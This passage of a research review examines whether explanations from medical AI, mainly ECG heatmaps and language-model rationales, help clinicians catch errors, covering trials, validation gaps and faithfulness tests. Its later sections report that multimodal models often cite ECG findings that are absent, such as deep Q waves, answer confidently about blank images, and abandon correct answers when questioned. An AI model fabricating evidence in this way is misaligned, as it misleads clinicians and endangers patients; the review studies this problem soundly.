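| ECG only | 57% | 85 s |
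| Diagnosis, at once | 75% | 86 s |
| Diagnosis and markings, at once | 76% | 101 s |
| Diagnosis, second stage | 70% | 57 s |
| Diagnosis and markings, second stage | 78% | 65 s |

Adding markings to a diagnosis raised accuracy by one point when both appeared at once and by eight when they came later. Physicians also felt more competent and secure when they had looked first. This favours the on-demand button that the Manchester clinicians suggested. But the advice was again always correct, so these figures correspond to the top row of the invented table and don't measure any harm from wrong advice. The University of Würzburg's *Clinician-AI Protocols* describes a planned follow-up that varies how reliable the help is.

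In *Painting the black box white* (2022), Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues had already used unreliable advice. They gave 20 ECGs to 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena. The supposed AI was right in 70% of cases, well above the doctors' own average. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and made eight of the 20 wrong or not fully relevant. To avoid arousing suspicion, the researchers made the diagnosis and explanation correct in each of the first five cases. The doctors gave a diagnosis after seeing the advice and could revise it after reading the explanation. Some also gave one before seeing any advice. The doctors rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a single quality score.

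Readers who rated the explanations highly also trusted AI more at the end of the study, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). They also changed their diagnoses more often in response to the AI. Yet readers rated correct explanations only slightly higher than flawed ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Whether an explanation was correct also had no significant effect on how often they changed their diagnoses. The study included only eight flawed explanations, too few to rule out a modest ability to spot them, but its results don't support treating a doctor's approval of an explanation as a sign that it is right.

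An explanation can be clear and reassuring and still mislead, a danger Cabitza and colleagues call the "white-box paradox". The residents in their experiment were probably more at risk of being misled than the specialists, since they rated the explanations higher and their trust in AI rose significantly during the experiment, while the specialists' trust did not.

None of these experiments shows whether a neural network's heatmap helps doctors reject the network's mistakes on an ECG. In October 2025, Bauer and colleagues registered a trial with a suitable comparison, *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*. They planned to collect about 130 observations from physicians and medical students looking for heart attacks. After a first round without help, half would see the AI's probability and the other half would see both the probability and a heatmap. The registration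 lists no results. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* cites a review that examined 45 studies and judged explainable AI for ECGs too fragmented and too little validated for deployment.

### Experiments with X-rays, scans and skin

There are more studies of medical images, though many are weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it rated most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation and found that counterfactuals did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and those outcomes don't show whether explanations improve decisions.

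Another of the eight did measure decisions. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The final 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant, and it may not have come from the heatmap, because the surgeons also got another look at the scan.

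In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and others who read X-rays saw a heatmap first and then the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. When the AI was correct, they did significantly better after seeing both than they had with the plain image. This result is evidence for the heatmap, diagnosis and confidence together, and most of that is advice rather than explanation. The stated confidence was not a reliable safeguard, as the AI gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

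Some experiments that tested only correct AI advice have found clear benefits from explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with a visual annotation on the image. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports better accuracy with explanations, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have worsened participants' performance. These results are relevant to a very accurate AI, whose users would rarely see a mistake, but they can't show whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes.

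The format of a language model's written explanation affects how doctors use it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to different formats and collected 2,020 diagnoses based on text and images. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news summary of the experiment, radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and they were also better at following its advice only when it was correct. A differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors routinely draw up themselves, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. That counts against the assumption that a familiar format makes an output easier to check. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because it gives radiologists intermediate claims to compare with the image, whereas a list of conditions gives only conclusions.

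Written explanations and heatmaps may work better together than alone. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared each with the combination, and deliberately included mistakes in the AI's predictions and explanations. The combination was the most useful. A reader with both can check whether the text describes the region the heatmap highlights.

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 asked primary care physicians and people without medical training to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. Some saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw one of several explanations, including text from a language model. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the benefits and risks varied with users' expertise. In some situations, the explanations did more harm than good, according to DHInsights (2026).

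### Who follows wrong advice

Wrong advice can sway doctors even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

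| Experience | Mammograms graded correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms graded correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a trial without incorrect suggestions would have missed the main difference between them. According to the review, the figures do not transfer directly to practice because the researchers simulated the AI. The figures do show how large a problem an explanation would have to solve.

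Routine ECG reading offers a rough comparison. In the Cedars-Sinai records, Chiu and colleagues found that doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the automated reports, while those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. The most senior group, with over 36 years, changed only 28.4%, so experience alone does not explain the differences. Accepting such reports uncritically would be risky. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared automatic readings of 526 patients' ECGs with a detailed analysis of the same traces and found about 39% of the readings incorrect.

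### The argument for testing instead of explanation

Since heatmaps have done so little to help clinicians catch mistakes, developers might do better to put their effort into testing. Several writers had made that case before most of these experiments took place. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Medicine already relies on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.
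2. Current explanation methods cannot tell a clinician whether a particular output is right.
3. Testing can show that a model is reliable without anyone understanding how it works.
4. Medical AI should therefore have to pass rigorous tests, and should not have to explain itself.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London compared medical AI with existing treatments, pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to verify that a method is accurate can matter more than being able to explain its results.

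In *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022) accept much of this. They note that doctors used general anaesthesia for many years without knowing exactly how it produces unconsciousness, though they did know its risks and benefits and how to use it. They conclude that an explanation of an AI system need only be sufficient for its clinical setting. Doctors can do without the mathematics, they argue, but almost always need to know what data the developers used. For example, one algorithm could tell melanomas from harmless moles only in good-quality photographs. A doctor who knows this can disregard its answer when the photograph is blurred.

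A model's inputs depend on each hospital's equipment, patients and recording habits, whereas a tablet contains the same compound everywhere. For a model, good results in one hospital are therefore weaker evidence about the next than they would be for a drug.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current methods cannot show that a particular output is correct. They noted that a heatmap can show which part of an image influenced a model, but not whether the model was right to use it. The doctor has to make that judgment, and may rely on whatever story seems plausible. They recommended thorough validation on patients from the original source and from elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations. They still saw a use for explanation methods in developing and auditing models.

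Jabbour's trial supports their claim about heatmaps. The heatmaps showed clinicians that a model was using irrelevant features, but the clinicians' accuracy barely recovered. The step-by-step reasoning in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because it improved radiologists' judgement of when to follow the advice. The claim is therefore well supported for heatmaps but does not extend to every explanation, and it is weaker against models that are interpretable by design.

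In 2021, Durán and Jongsma proposed a theory of why testing can be enough, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process behind it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of that can come from validation, tests of how well the algorithm performs under altered conditions, its record in use, and expert knowledge. They added that a trustworthy output does not by itself settle what a doctor should do, since the decision also depends on the patient's values and interests.

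### Replies in favour of explanation

Amann and colleagues had already argued against this view in 2020. They examined explainability from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, and concluded that leaving it out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine. Kundu took the same side in a short 2021 article, *AI in medicine must be explainable*.

Part of the case for explanations concerns responsibility. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that a clinician who does not know how a system produced an output cannot make a well-informed choice about it, and can only decide whether to rely on the system at all. This objection to unexplained AI would apply even if explanations did not improve accuracy, so experiments on accuracy cannot settle it. It assumes that the explanation reflects what the model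 used, because a clinician with a false account of the output is no better informed.

A more practical argument for explanations is that even if validation shows a model is right 90% of the time, a doctor still needs to know whether it is wrong about a particular patient. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) says that clinicians must be able to judge when an output deserves confidence, and that this depends on clinical plausibility at least as much as on performance figures. Doctors do need to make this judgment, but an explanation helps only if those who read it reject more of the wrong outputs without also rejecting more of the right ones. Jabbour's heatmaps did not clearly achieve this.

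Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues describe a case that is harder for supporters of testing to answer. A model for predicting death from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. In the hospitals that supplied the data, these patients often went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital using the model to decide whom to admit could have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

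Testing the model's accuracy on more records from the same hospitals would probably have missed the problem, because the low risks it predicted for patients with asthma would have matched their low death rates. A trial in which the model guided admissions might have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients in danger. Someone had to see that the model treated asthma as protective and know enough about hospital care to understand why. This is a strong argument for having experts examine a model before anyone uses it, but a weaker one for showing an explanation to every doctor at the bedside. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept the case for expert review without giving up their main point.

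### Accurate advice that changes nothing

The argument that tested accuracy is enough also depends on clinicians acting on accurate advice, and they don't always. Hildt discusses a system developed with emergency services in Copenhagen that listened to calls and alerted the dispatcher, without giving reasons, when it suspected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster, although a smaller share of its alarms were correct.

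Researchers then ran a randomised trial on live calls. The system again detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, but dispatchers who received its alerts seem to have largely ignored them, and did not identify significantly more arrests than those who worked without alerts.

Hildt suggests that the missing explanations could have played an essential role, since dispatchers had no way to tell whether an alarm was right. Other possible causes are poor training, lack of trust and the number of false alarms. Each false alarm could send an ambulance to the wrong place. No study has investigated the reasons, and no group in the trial received explained alerts. The trial is therefore poor evidence that explanations would have helped, but much better evidence that testing an algorithm alone does not predict how people will use it. The Würzburg physicians averaged only 80% even when they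 were shown the correct diagnosis.

A useful test therefore has to measure the decisions of clinicians working with the AI, including on cases where it is wrong. It can also vary the explanation to measure its effect. A stricter version would include a group given false explanations, to separate the value of an explanation's content from the persuasive effect of having any explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled which patient features were matched with which contributions to the recommended dose, without telling the doctors.

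### How much testing takes place

The Manchester clinicians could do without explanations "as long as the system is accurate", and Ghassemi and colleagues' recommendation depends on rigorous validation. Both positions offer patients little protection if nobody tests the system.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched a public trial registry and the medical literature for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered trial, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another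 substitute for such outcomes.

Heart devices were more likely than most to have registered trials. Twelve of 126 did, compared with three of 1,059 radiology devices. Most of the trials were small, with 500 participants or fewer in 25 of the 34. Industry sponsored 32, and only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports similar results for an earlier group of 691 devices, cleared from 1995 to 2023. Just over half had any published details of a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. The median sample size, where available, was 300.

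Developers may have tested the other 1,354 devices in ways that the figure of three does not count. Ghassemi and colleagues asked for validation on new patients, which a developer can do with stored ECGs and without a trial of patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and they acknowledge that manufacturers may hold unpublished ones. They also did not compare AI devices with devices that do not use AI, so the gap may not be specific to AI. They do show that doctors and hospitals usually cannot find public evidence that a cleared AI device makes patients better off.

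This weakens the case for relying on validation as developers now practise it, but it does not strengthen the case for explanations, because Abulibdeh and colleagues did not record which devices provided explanations or whether those devices worked better. A heatmap cannot make up for the lack of a proper test, and it may make a device that has not been properly tested look more dependable than it is. One example they give is a sepsis warning system in use at more than half of US hospitals. An outside evaluation compared its alerts with what happened to patients and found that it missed 67% of those with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

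## Whether an explanation shows what the model used

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what experts expect to see, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. A cardiologist can judge plausibility by looking at a heatmap, and the clinicians who said they liked heatmaps had little else to judge them by. Faithfulness depends on the calculations inside the network, so nobody can judge it from the heatmap alone.

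Suppose that one hospital supplied most of the ischaemia cases in a training set, and that its ECG machine added a faint hum to every recording. A network could learn to detect the hum instead of the disease. A heatmap that coloured the ST segments would then be plausible but unfaithful, and it would reassure a cardiologist about a network that will fail at the next hospital. A heatmap that coloured the hum would be faithful and would reveal the fault, even though it would look implausible to the cardiologist.

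Something similar probably happened in Jabbour's trial, where the heatmaps for a model biased against older patients highlighted low bone density. But a poor explanation method can also produce an odd heatmap for a sound network, and the reader can't tell whether the method or the network is flawed.

### Comparing heatmaps with cardiology guidelines

In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) measured the plausibility of 13 attribution methods across thousands of heartbeats instead of a few chosen examples. They trained four networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second ECGs. Each network detected one condition: ischaemia, right bundle branch block, left bundle branch block, or atrioventricular (AV) block, in which the signal from the atria reaches the ventricles late or not at all. The networks' AUCs ranged from 0.93 to 0.99.

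Two cardiologists then defined a mask for each condition, meaning the part of the heartbeat that guidelines tell doctors to examine. The mask covered the PR interval for AV block, the ST segment for ischaemia and the QRS complex for both bundle branch blocks. For every ECG in which a network had correctly found its condition, the researchers computed a heatmap with each method, cut out two heartbeats and stretched them to a standard length. They kept only positive scores, which count in favour of the diagnosis, and calculated

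coverage = total score inside the mask / total score

The masks differ in length, so random colouring would achieve different coverage for each condition. For ischaemia, chance coverage is 38.1%. To allow for this, the researchers calculated

normalised coverage = (coverage − chance) / (1 − chance)

A value of 100% means all the colour falls inside the mask, 0% is no better than chance, and a negative value means the region doctors would examine contains less colour than expected by chance.

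One widely used method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the values that contributed. A common version, LRP-ε, put only 4.6% of its score for ischaemia in the ST segment. With a correction called SIGN, the same method put 63.8% there. The normalised figures are

LRP-ε: (0.046 − 0.381) / (1 − 0.381) ≈ −54%

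LRP-ε with SIGN: (0.638 − 0.381) / (1 − 0.381) ≈ 42%

The network and the ECGs were the same in both cases. Normalised coverage for seven of the 13 methods was as follows.

| Method | AV block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% |
| Gradient × SIGN | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient × input | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
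| Gradient | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| Integrated gradients | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% |
| DeepSHAP | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| LRP-ε | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. Ischaemia was the worst condition for 12 of them. A researcher who tested LRP-ε only on bundle branch blocks would have thought it excellent, and one who looked only at its average over all four conditions, 39.4%, would also have missed the failure. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore ranked methods by their worst result, because a hospital that installs one method will use it for whatever condition a patient has.

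### Why tall waves attract the colour

The methods that failed on ischaemia tended to colour the tallest parts of the trace whatever the diagnosis. The cause is easiest to see in gradient × input, which multiplies the voltage at each point by the gradient (how much the output would change if that voltage changed slightly). The numbers below are invented.

| | Voltage | Gradient per mV | Gradient × voltage | Gradient × sign of voltage |
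|---|---|---|---|---|
| R peak | 1.2 mV | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Point in the ST segment | 0.1 mV | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

The output is eight times as sensitive to the ST segment as to the R peak, but the R peak gets the higher score because it is twelve times as tall. SIGN replaces the voltage with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, so height no longer affects the score and the ST segment gets the higher score.

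Across the four networks, the average rank correlation between a method's scores and the height of the trace was 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.67 for LRP-ε, and between 0.03 and 0.16 for the three methods that used SIGN. Gumpfer and colleagues point out that some correlation is inevitable when a method multiplies by the voltage. They consider the failure on ischaemia better evidence, because it shows the bias shifting colour away from the region that defines the disease.

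The rationale for multiplying by the voltage is that, in a purely linear model, the product is exactly what each point adds to the output compared with a flat line. But every heartbeat has a tall QRS complex, so comparing it with a flat line reveals little about how this patient differs from a healthy one. Even a correctly calculated score for the R peak may therefore not answer the cardiologist's question.

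Leaving out the voltage altogether is not enough. The plain gradient had almost no correlation with height, but it scored −8.6% on ischaemia, compared with 22.8% for the gradient multiplied by the sign of the voltage. One reason is that ischaemia can lower the ST segment as well as raise it. If the voltage is −0.1 mV and the gradient is −0.8, lowering the segment further would raise the model's output, so the lowered segment supports the diagnosis. The plain gradient gives it a negative score, which the coverage calculation discards. Multiplying by the sign changes the score to +0.8.

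The researchers disclose that they invented SIGN in earlier work, and they have released their code. Shifting the edges of the masks slightly made little difference to the ranking. When they widened the masks by 20 of the 500 time steps at each edge, several of the failing methods rose above chance, because the masks then included part of the tall QRS complex. LRP-ε with SIGN still had the best worst-case result. The experiment covered one network design and no rhythm disorders, and a method received full credit for colouring the right part of the heartbeat even in a lead that doctors would not use for that condition.

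### What agreement with guidelines leaves open

Gumpfer and colleagues state plainly that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. If the ischaemia network had relied on R peaks and ignored the ST segment, LRP-ε would have been the more faithful method, and SIGN would have wrongly suggested that the network used the ST segment. The difference between 4.6% and 63.8% shows that the two methods can't be equally faithful to the same network, but it doesn't show which is better.

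The researchers have indirect reasons to think the networks used the guideline features. The networks were accurate, and earlier work on the same design found that it focused on the leads doctors would choose. But a network can be accurate on a test set by using a shortcut that works throughout that set, and the earlier finding also came from attribution methods.

Developers can also make heatmaps more plausible by changing the network's input. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained two identical networks to detect a dangerously long QT interval from images of single heartbeats. They trained one on ordinary black traces and the other on traces with the area under the QT interval filled in with colours based on a clinical risk chart. On ECGs from people with epilepsy, the network with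 colour reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the one without. Its heatmaps also matched the QT region more closely with seven of eight attribution methods at the first visit, and with all eight at a later one.

Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the colours filled the same region the researchers used to score the heatmaps, and the risk chart that determined the colours also determined the correct answers. The researchers interpret the result as the network using medical knowledge they had built into the image. They also scored faithfulness separately from location, by altering the highlighted regions and measuring how much the predicted risk changed.

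### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

If the coloured points really drove the output, erasing them should change it quickly, while erasing uncoloured points should change it little. Researchers often plot the output as they delete points in order of importance, and again as they add the points back to a blank or blurred input. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on image models, combines the two curves into one score:

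faithfulness score = area under the insertion curve − area under the deletion curve

A good ranking of points makes the output rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so the score is high.

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, ran a deletion test and several others on 12 attribution methods. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses using 873,710 ECGs from the University Medical Center Utrecht, each reduced to one typical beat. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, so poor heatmaps were not due to poor networks. In each of the deletion test's 30 steps, the researchers took the 1% of points with the highest remaining scores and replaced them with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus a little random noise. The methods differed in how well they identified points that mattered to the network's accuracy.

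The main objection to deletion tests is that they create ECGs no heart could produce. If someone flattens a QRS complex, the output may fall because the network was relying on that complex, or because the altered trace is unlike anything in its training data. Gumpfer and colleagues chose not to run deletion tests for this reason. Interpolation makes the altered trace less strange but doesn't restore a normal heartbeat.

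The score also depends on what replaces the deleted points. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used two kinds of replacement because earlier work had found such scores sensitive to this choice. A method can therefore rank well with blurring and badly with noise, even though the network and the heatmap are the same.

ECGs complicate this test because some leads repeat information from others. Lead III equals lead II minus lead I, so a network that relied on lead III could recover much of what it needed from the other two after someone erased lead III. The output would barely change, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted lead III would fail the test. Arends and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their networks only leads I, II and V1 to V6, none of which can be calculated exactly from the rest.

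### Randomising the network

A faithful heatmap should depend on what the network learned. To check this, a researcher can replace the network's parameters with random numbers, which destroys its ability to diagnose, and draw the heatmap again. If the new heatmap looks like the old one, the method does not show what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to attribution methods, credits this test to Adebayo and colleagues. They also proposed retraining the network on shuffled labels, which should change the heatmap too.

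Arends and colleagues randomised a network for atrial fibrillation one layer at a time, starting from the output. With every heatmap method, the correlation between old and new heatmaps dropped within the first three steps, along with the network's accuracy. For most methods it fell almost to zero. Saliency, SmoothGrad (which averages saliency maps over slightly noisy copies of the ECG) and guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network) still showed some correlation when the whole network was random. Part of their heatmaps must therefore come from the ECG itself or from the network's design.

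That result makes it harder to choose a method. In their own checks, Wagner and colleagues had found saliency the most sensible of four methods. SmoothGrad also looked good in another Utrecht test, where its heatmaps changed least when the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, with an average correlation of 0.82. But a heatmap that partly traces the shape of the ECG will look stable whatever the network has learned.

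*X-Beat* (2026), a system that reads images of ECGs, uses Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's late layers. Its developers used a randomisation test to check whether these heatmaps reflected what the network had learned or only its architecture. Even a clear pass would not show that the colours were in the right places. A program that coloured every ECG at random would also pass, because its heatmaps would differ each time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the test necessary but not sufficient for this reason.

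The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, compared one method's heatmaps before and after randomisation. Their cosine similarity, on which 1 means that two maps have the same pattern, was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the highest-scoring tenths of the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass. Smooth heatmaps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

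The choice of layers to randomise also matters. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes a variant of LRP in which changes to the final layers hardly affect the scores passed back to the image. For this mathematical reason, randomising those layers barely changes the heatmap, even if the heatmap depends on what the earlier layers learned.

### Planting a known answer

Deletion and randomisation test a heatmap without anyone knowing what the network uses. Researchers can instead set a task where they know in advance which part of the input matters. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to estimate the height of the P, R or T wave in each lead. A heatmap for the height of the T wave in lead V2 should highlight that wave in that lead. The researchers measured the share of the attribution that fell in the correct lead and how tightly it clustered in time. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP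 all spread attribution too widely in time, and only saliency stayed focused.

The task is clean, but measuring a wave is much simpler than diagnosing a disease. A network can also estimate the wave in one limb lead from two others. If it does, colour in a "wrong" lead would correctly show what it used.

Another approach is to plant a false clue in the training data. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, studied artefacts in four medical datasets, including one of ECGs, and introduced some of the artefacts themselves. A researcher could, for example, add static noise to ECGs with a particular label. A network trained on these recordings can learn to rely on the noise, and an explanation method should reveal when it does. Similar clues occur in real data. Pahde and colleagues cite networks for detecting pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital system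 had taken the X-ray, because pneumonia was more common in some systems than in others.

Many methods for finding such shortcuts search for outliers, meaning recordings whose explanations look unlike the rest. These methods could miss a common artefact, because if half of the ECGs with a certain label carried the noise, their explanations would not be unusual.

Once someone has found a few affected recordings, concept scores can help to find the others. Pahde and colleagues compute a direction in one of the network's inner layers that represents the artefact, much as TCAV does for a clinical concept. They then score each recording by how far its inner values point in that direction:

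bias score = **h** · **a**(*x*)

Here **h** is the direction and **a**(*x*) is the list of values that recording *x* produces in that layer. People inspect the highest-scoring recordings, correct any wrong labels and recompute the direction. They can also use the direction to make a heatmap that helps show where the artefact is.

Planted clues are a limited test because researchers know what they are looking for, and real artefacts may be subtler. Pahde and colleagues note that some have no particular location, such as a slight shift in brightness from one scanner. The equivalent on an ECG would be a filter that slightly smooths the whole trace, which no heatmap could mark clearly. Researchers also have to confirm that the network uses the planted clue, for example by adding it to clean ECGs and checking whether the output changes. If the network doesn't use the clue, a heatmap that leaves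 it unmarked is correct.

Comparing several methods is an easier check, and Jang and Jo suggest that it can reveal inconsistent explanations. However, agreement between methods is weaker evidence than disagreement. Arends and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.96 between methods with closely related formulas and uniformly low correlations between methods from different families. Two methods may therefore agree because they share the same arithmetic, including a bias toward tall waves.

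Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution methods need task-specific checks and that their current reliability limits their use in healthcare. They suggest that interpretable designs or counterfactuals may work better. FactorECG, an interpretable design, comes from the same hospital.

### Written rationales from language models

A reader can check each claim in a written rationale and may find that it cites the wrong criterion for a diagnosis or describes a feature that isn't on the ECG. But even if every claim is true, the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

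Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, built an automatic check for the first two problems. They had a second AI system split each rationale into separate findings and write a short program to look for each one in the recorded signal. They also compared the reasoning with published diagnostic criteria. On cardiologists' notes, the signal check confirmed every finding in 67% of notes. After the researchers reversed the descriptions, for example by changing a raised ST segment to a lowered one, it confirmed every finding in only 12%. The check is therefore useful but makes mistakes, usually in locating where waves begin and end.

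Most of the models' rationales did not meet this standard. Two models trained on medical signals did best on questions about rhythm and wave shape, where the check confirmed every finding in 25–30% of their rationales. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, scored 15–16% on all four sets of questions. Most other results were below 10%. But the check confirmed at least half the findings in 70–80% of rationales, so a typical rationale mixed true statements with false ones.

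In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack and cited deep Q waves, a recognised sign of one, but the ECG had none. Across models, diagnostic accuracy correlated at 0.70 with how well the reasoning matched medical criteria, but at only 0.18 with whether the cited findings were on the ECG. A model's diagnostic accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it describes the ECG correctly.

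Xu and colleagues infer that the model produced the diagnosis first and fabricated the evidence afterwards. That is likely, but a false finding in the rationale doesn't prove it. If the model had misclassified noise as a Q wave and relied on it, the rationale would faithfully describe an error. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to change the ECG and see how the answer and the rationale respond.

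Chung and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*. They turned 17 diagnoses into chains of multiple-choice questions, with more than 6,400 examples. For each finding, a model had to choose the relevant criterion, decide whether the ECG met it, identify the leads and the section of the trace that showed it, choose the range for any measurement, and decide whether the evidence was sufficient. No model completed more than about 7% of the chains without a mistake. On a smaller set of the same questions, two physicians completed between 51% and 76%.

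The percentages of correct answers on the smaller set drawn from PTB-XL show where the models went wrong.

| Step | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the criterion | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Decide whether the finding is present | 73% | 61% | 90–93% |
| Choose the right leads | 54% | 68% | 98–100% |
| Choose the right section of the trace | 26% | 53% | 99–100% |
| Choose the right measurement range | 30% | 36% | 95–100% |

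The models could name the signs of a diagnosis but often couldn't find them on the ECG. Oh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training. Many of the example explanations used to train ECG language models were written by another language model that was given the diagnosis but not the ECG. A model trained on these examples learns to list the textbook signs of a diagnosis whether or not they appear on the ECG.

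The researchers then repeated the questions with the ECG removed or replaced by an unrelated patient's. The three models had originally given the correct initial diagnosis in 58–86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Without the right ECG, their accuracy fell to 50–56%, roughly the level of guessing. Yet the average number of steps they got through for each finding stayed at 72–91% of its original level. The models used the ECG to reach an overall impression but relied on it much less for the supporting details.

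Part of that result was unavoidable, because choosing the right criterion requires medical knowledge but not the ECG. The models also needed the ECG for some chains. ECG-R1, a model designed to read ECGs, completed 6.4% of the PTB-XL chains with the ECG and 0.4% without it. The test also used questions with fixed answers, whereas a doctor would normally see free text. But when three models could give locations and measurements in their own words, they did slightly worse.

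*ECG-R1* (2026) describes a model designed to fix this kind of problem. The paper reports that severe hallucinations are widespread among models that read ECGs, and describes training its own model on measured features and rewarding it for citing diagnostic evidence. The model answered 86% of the initial PTB-XL questions correctly but was less accurate on the chains of evidence. Oh and colleagues found that it handled unfamiliar question formats poorly, so its scores may understate what it can detect.

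Models may also describe images they haven't received. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, gave a leading general-purpose model 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing examination, each with an image such as an ECG or X-ray. They then replaced the images with blank white rectangles. The model's responses mentioned the missing image in 35 cases, but 29 of those responses still gave a confident answer. For 38 of the questions, selected from an earlier experiment, the written details alone were enough for the model to answer correctly and consistently, so a correct diagnosis on such a question is not evidence that the model used the image.

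Asking a model whether it is sure may not help a doctor spot an invented answer. When Felizzi and colleagues tried this, the model changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one, so changing an answer was not a sign that it lacked evidence. The questioning also introduced errors. On the 38 questions the model could answer from the text, 100 answers had changed by the end of the questioning, and 99 of them went from right to wrong.

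Better tests alter the evidence that an explanation cites. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) proposes editing the image feature named in a model's explanation, then checking whether the answer and the explanation change to match. For example, if a model's explanation cited missing P waves on an ECG as the reason for diagnosing atrial fibrillation, a researcher could add P waves and run the model again. If the new explanation still cited missing P waves, the model would fail the test. If the explanation dropped that claim but the diagnosis stayed the same, the researcher would know that the missing P waves had not been decisive, although the irregular rhythm might still justify the diagnosis.

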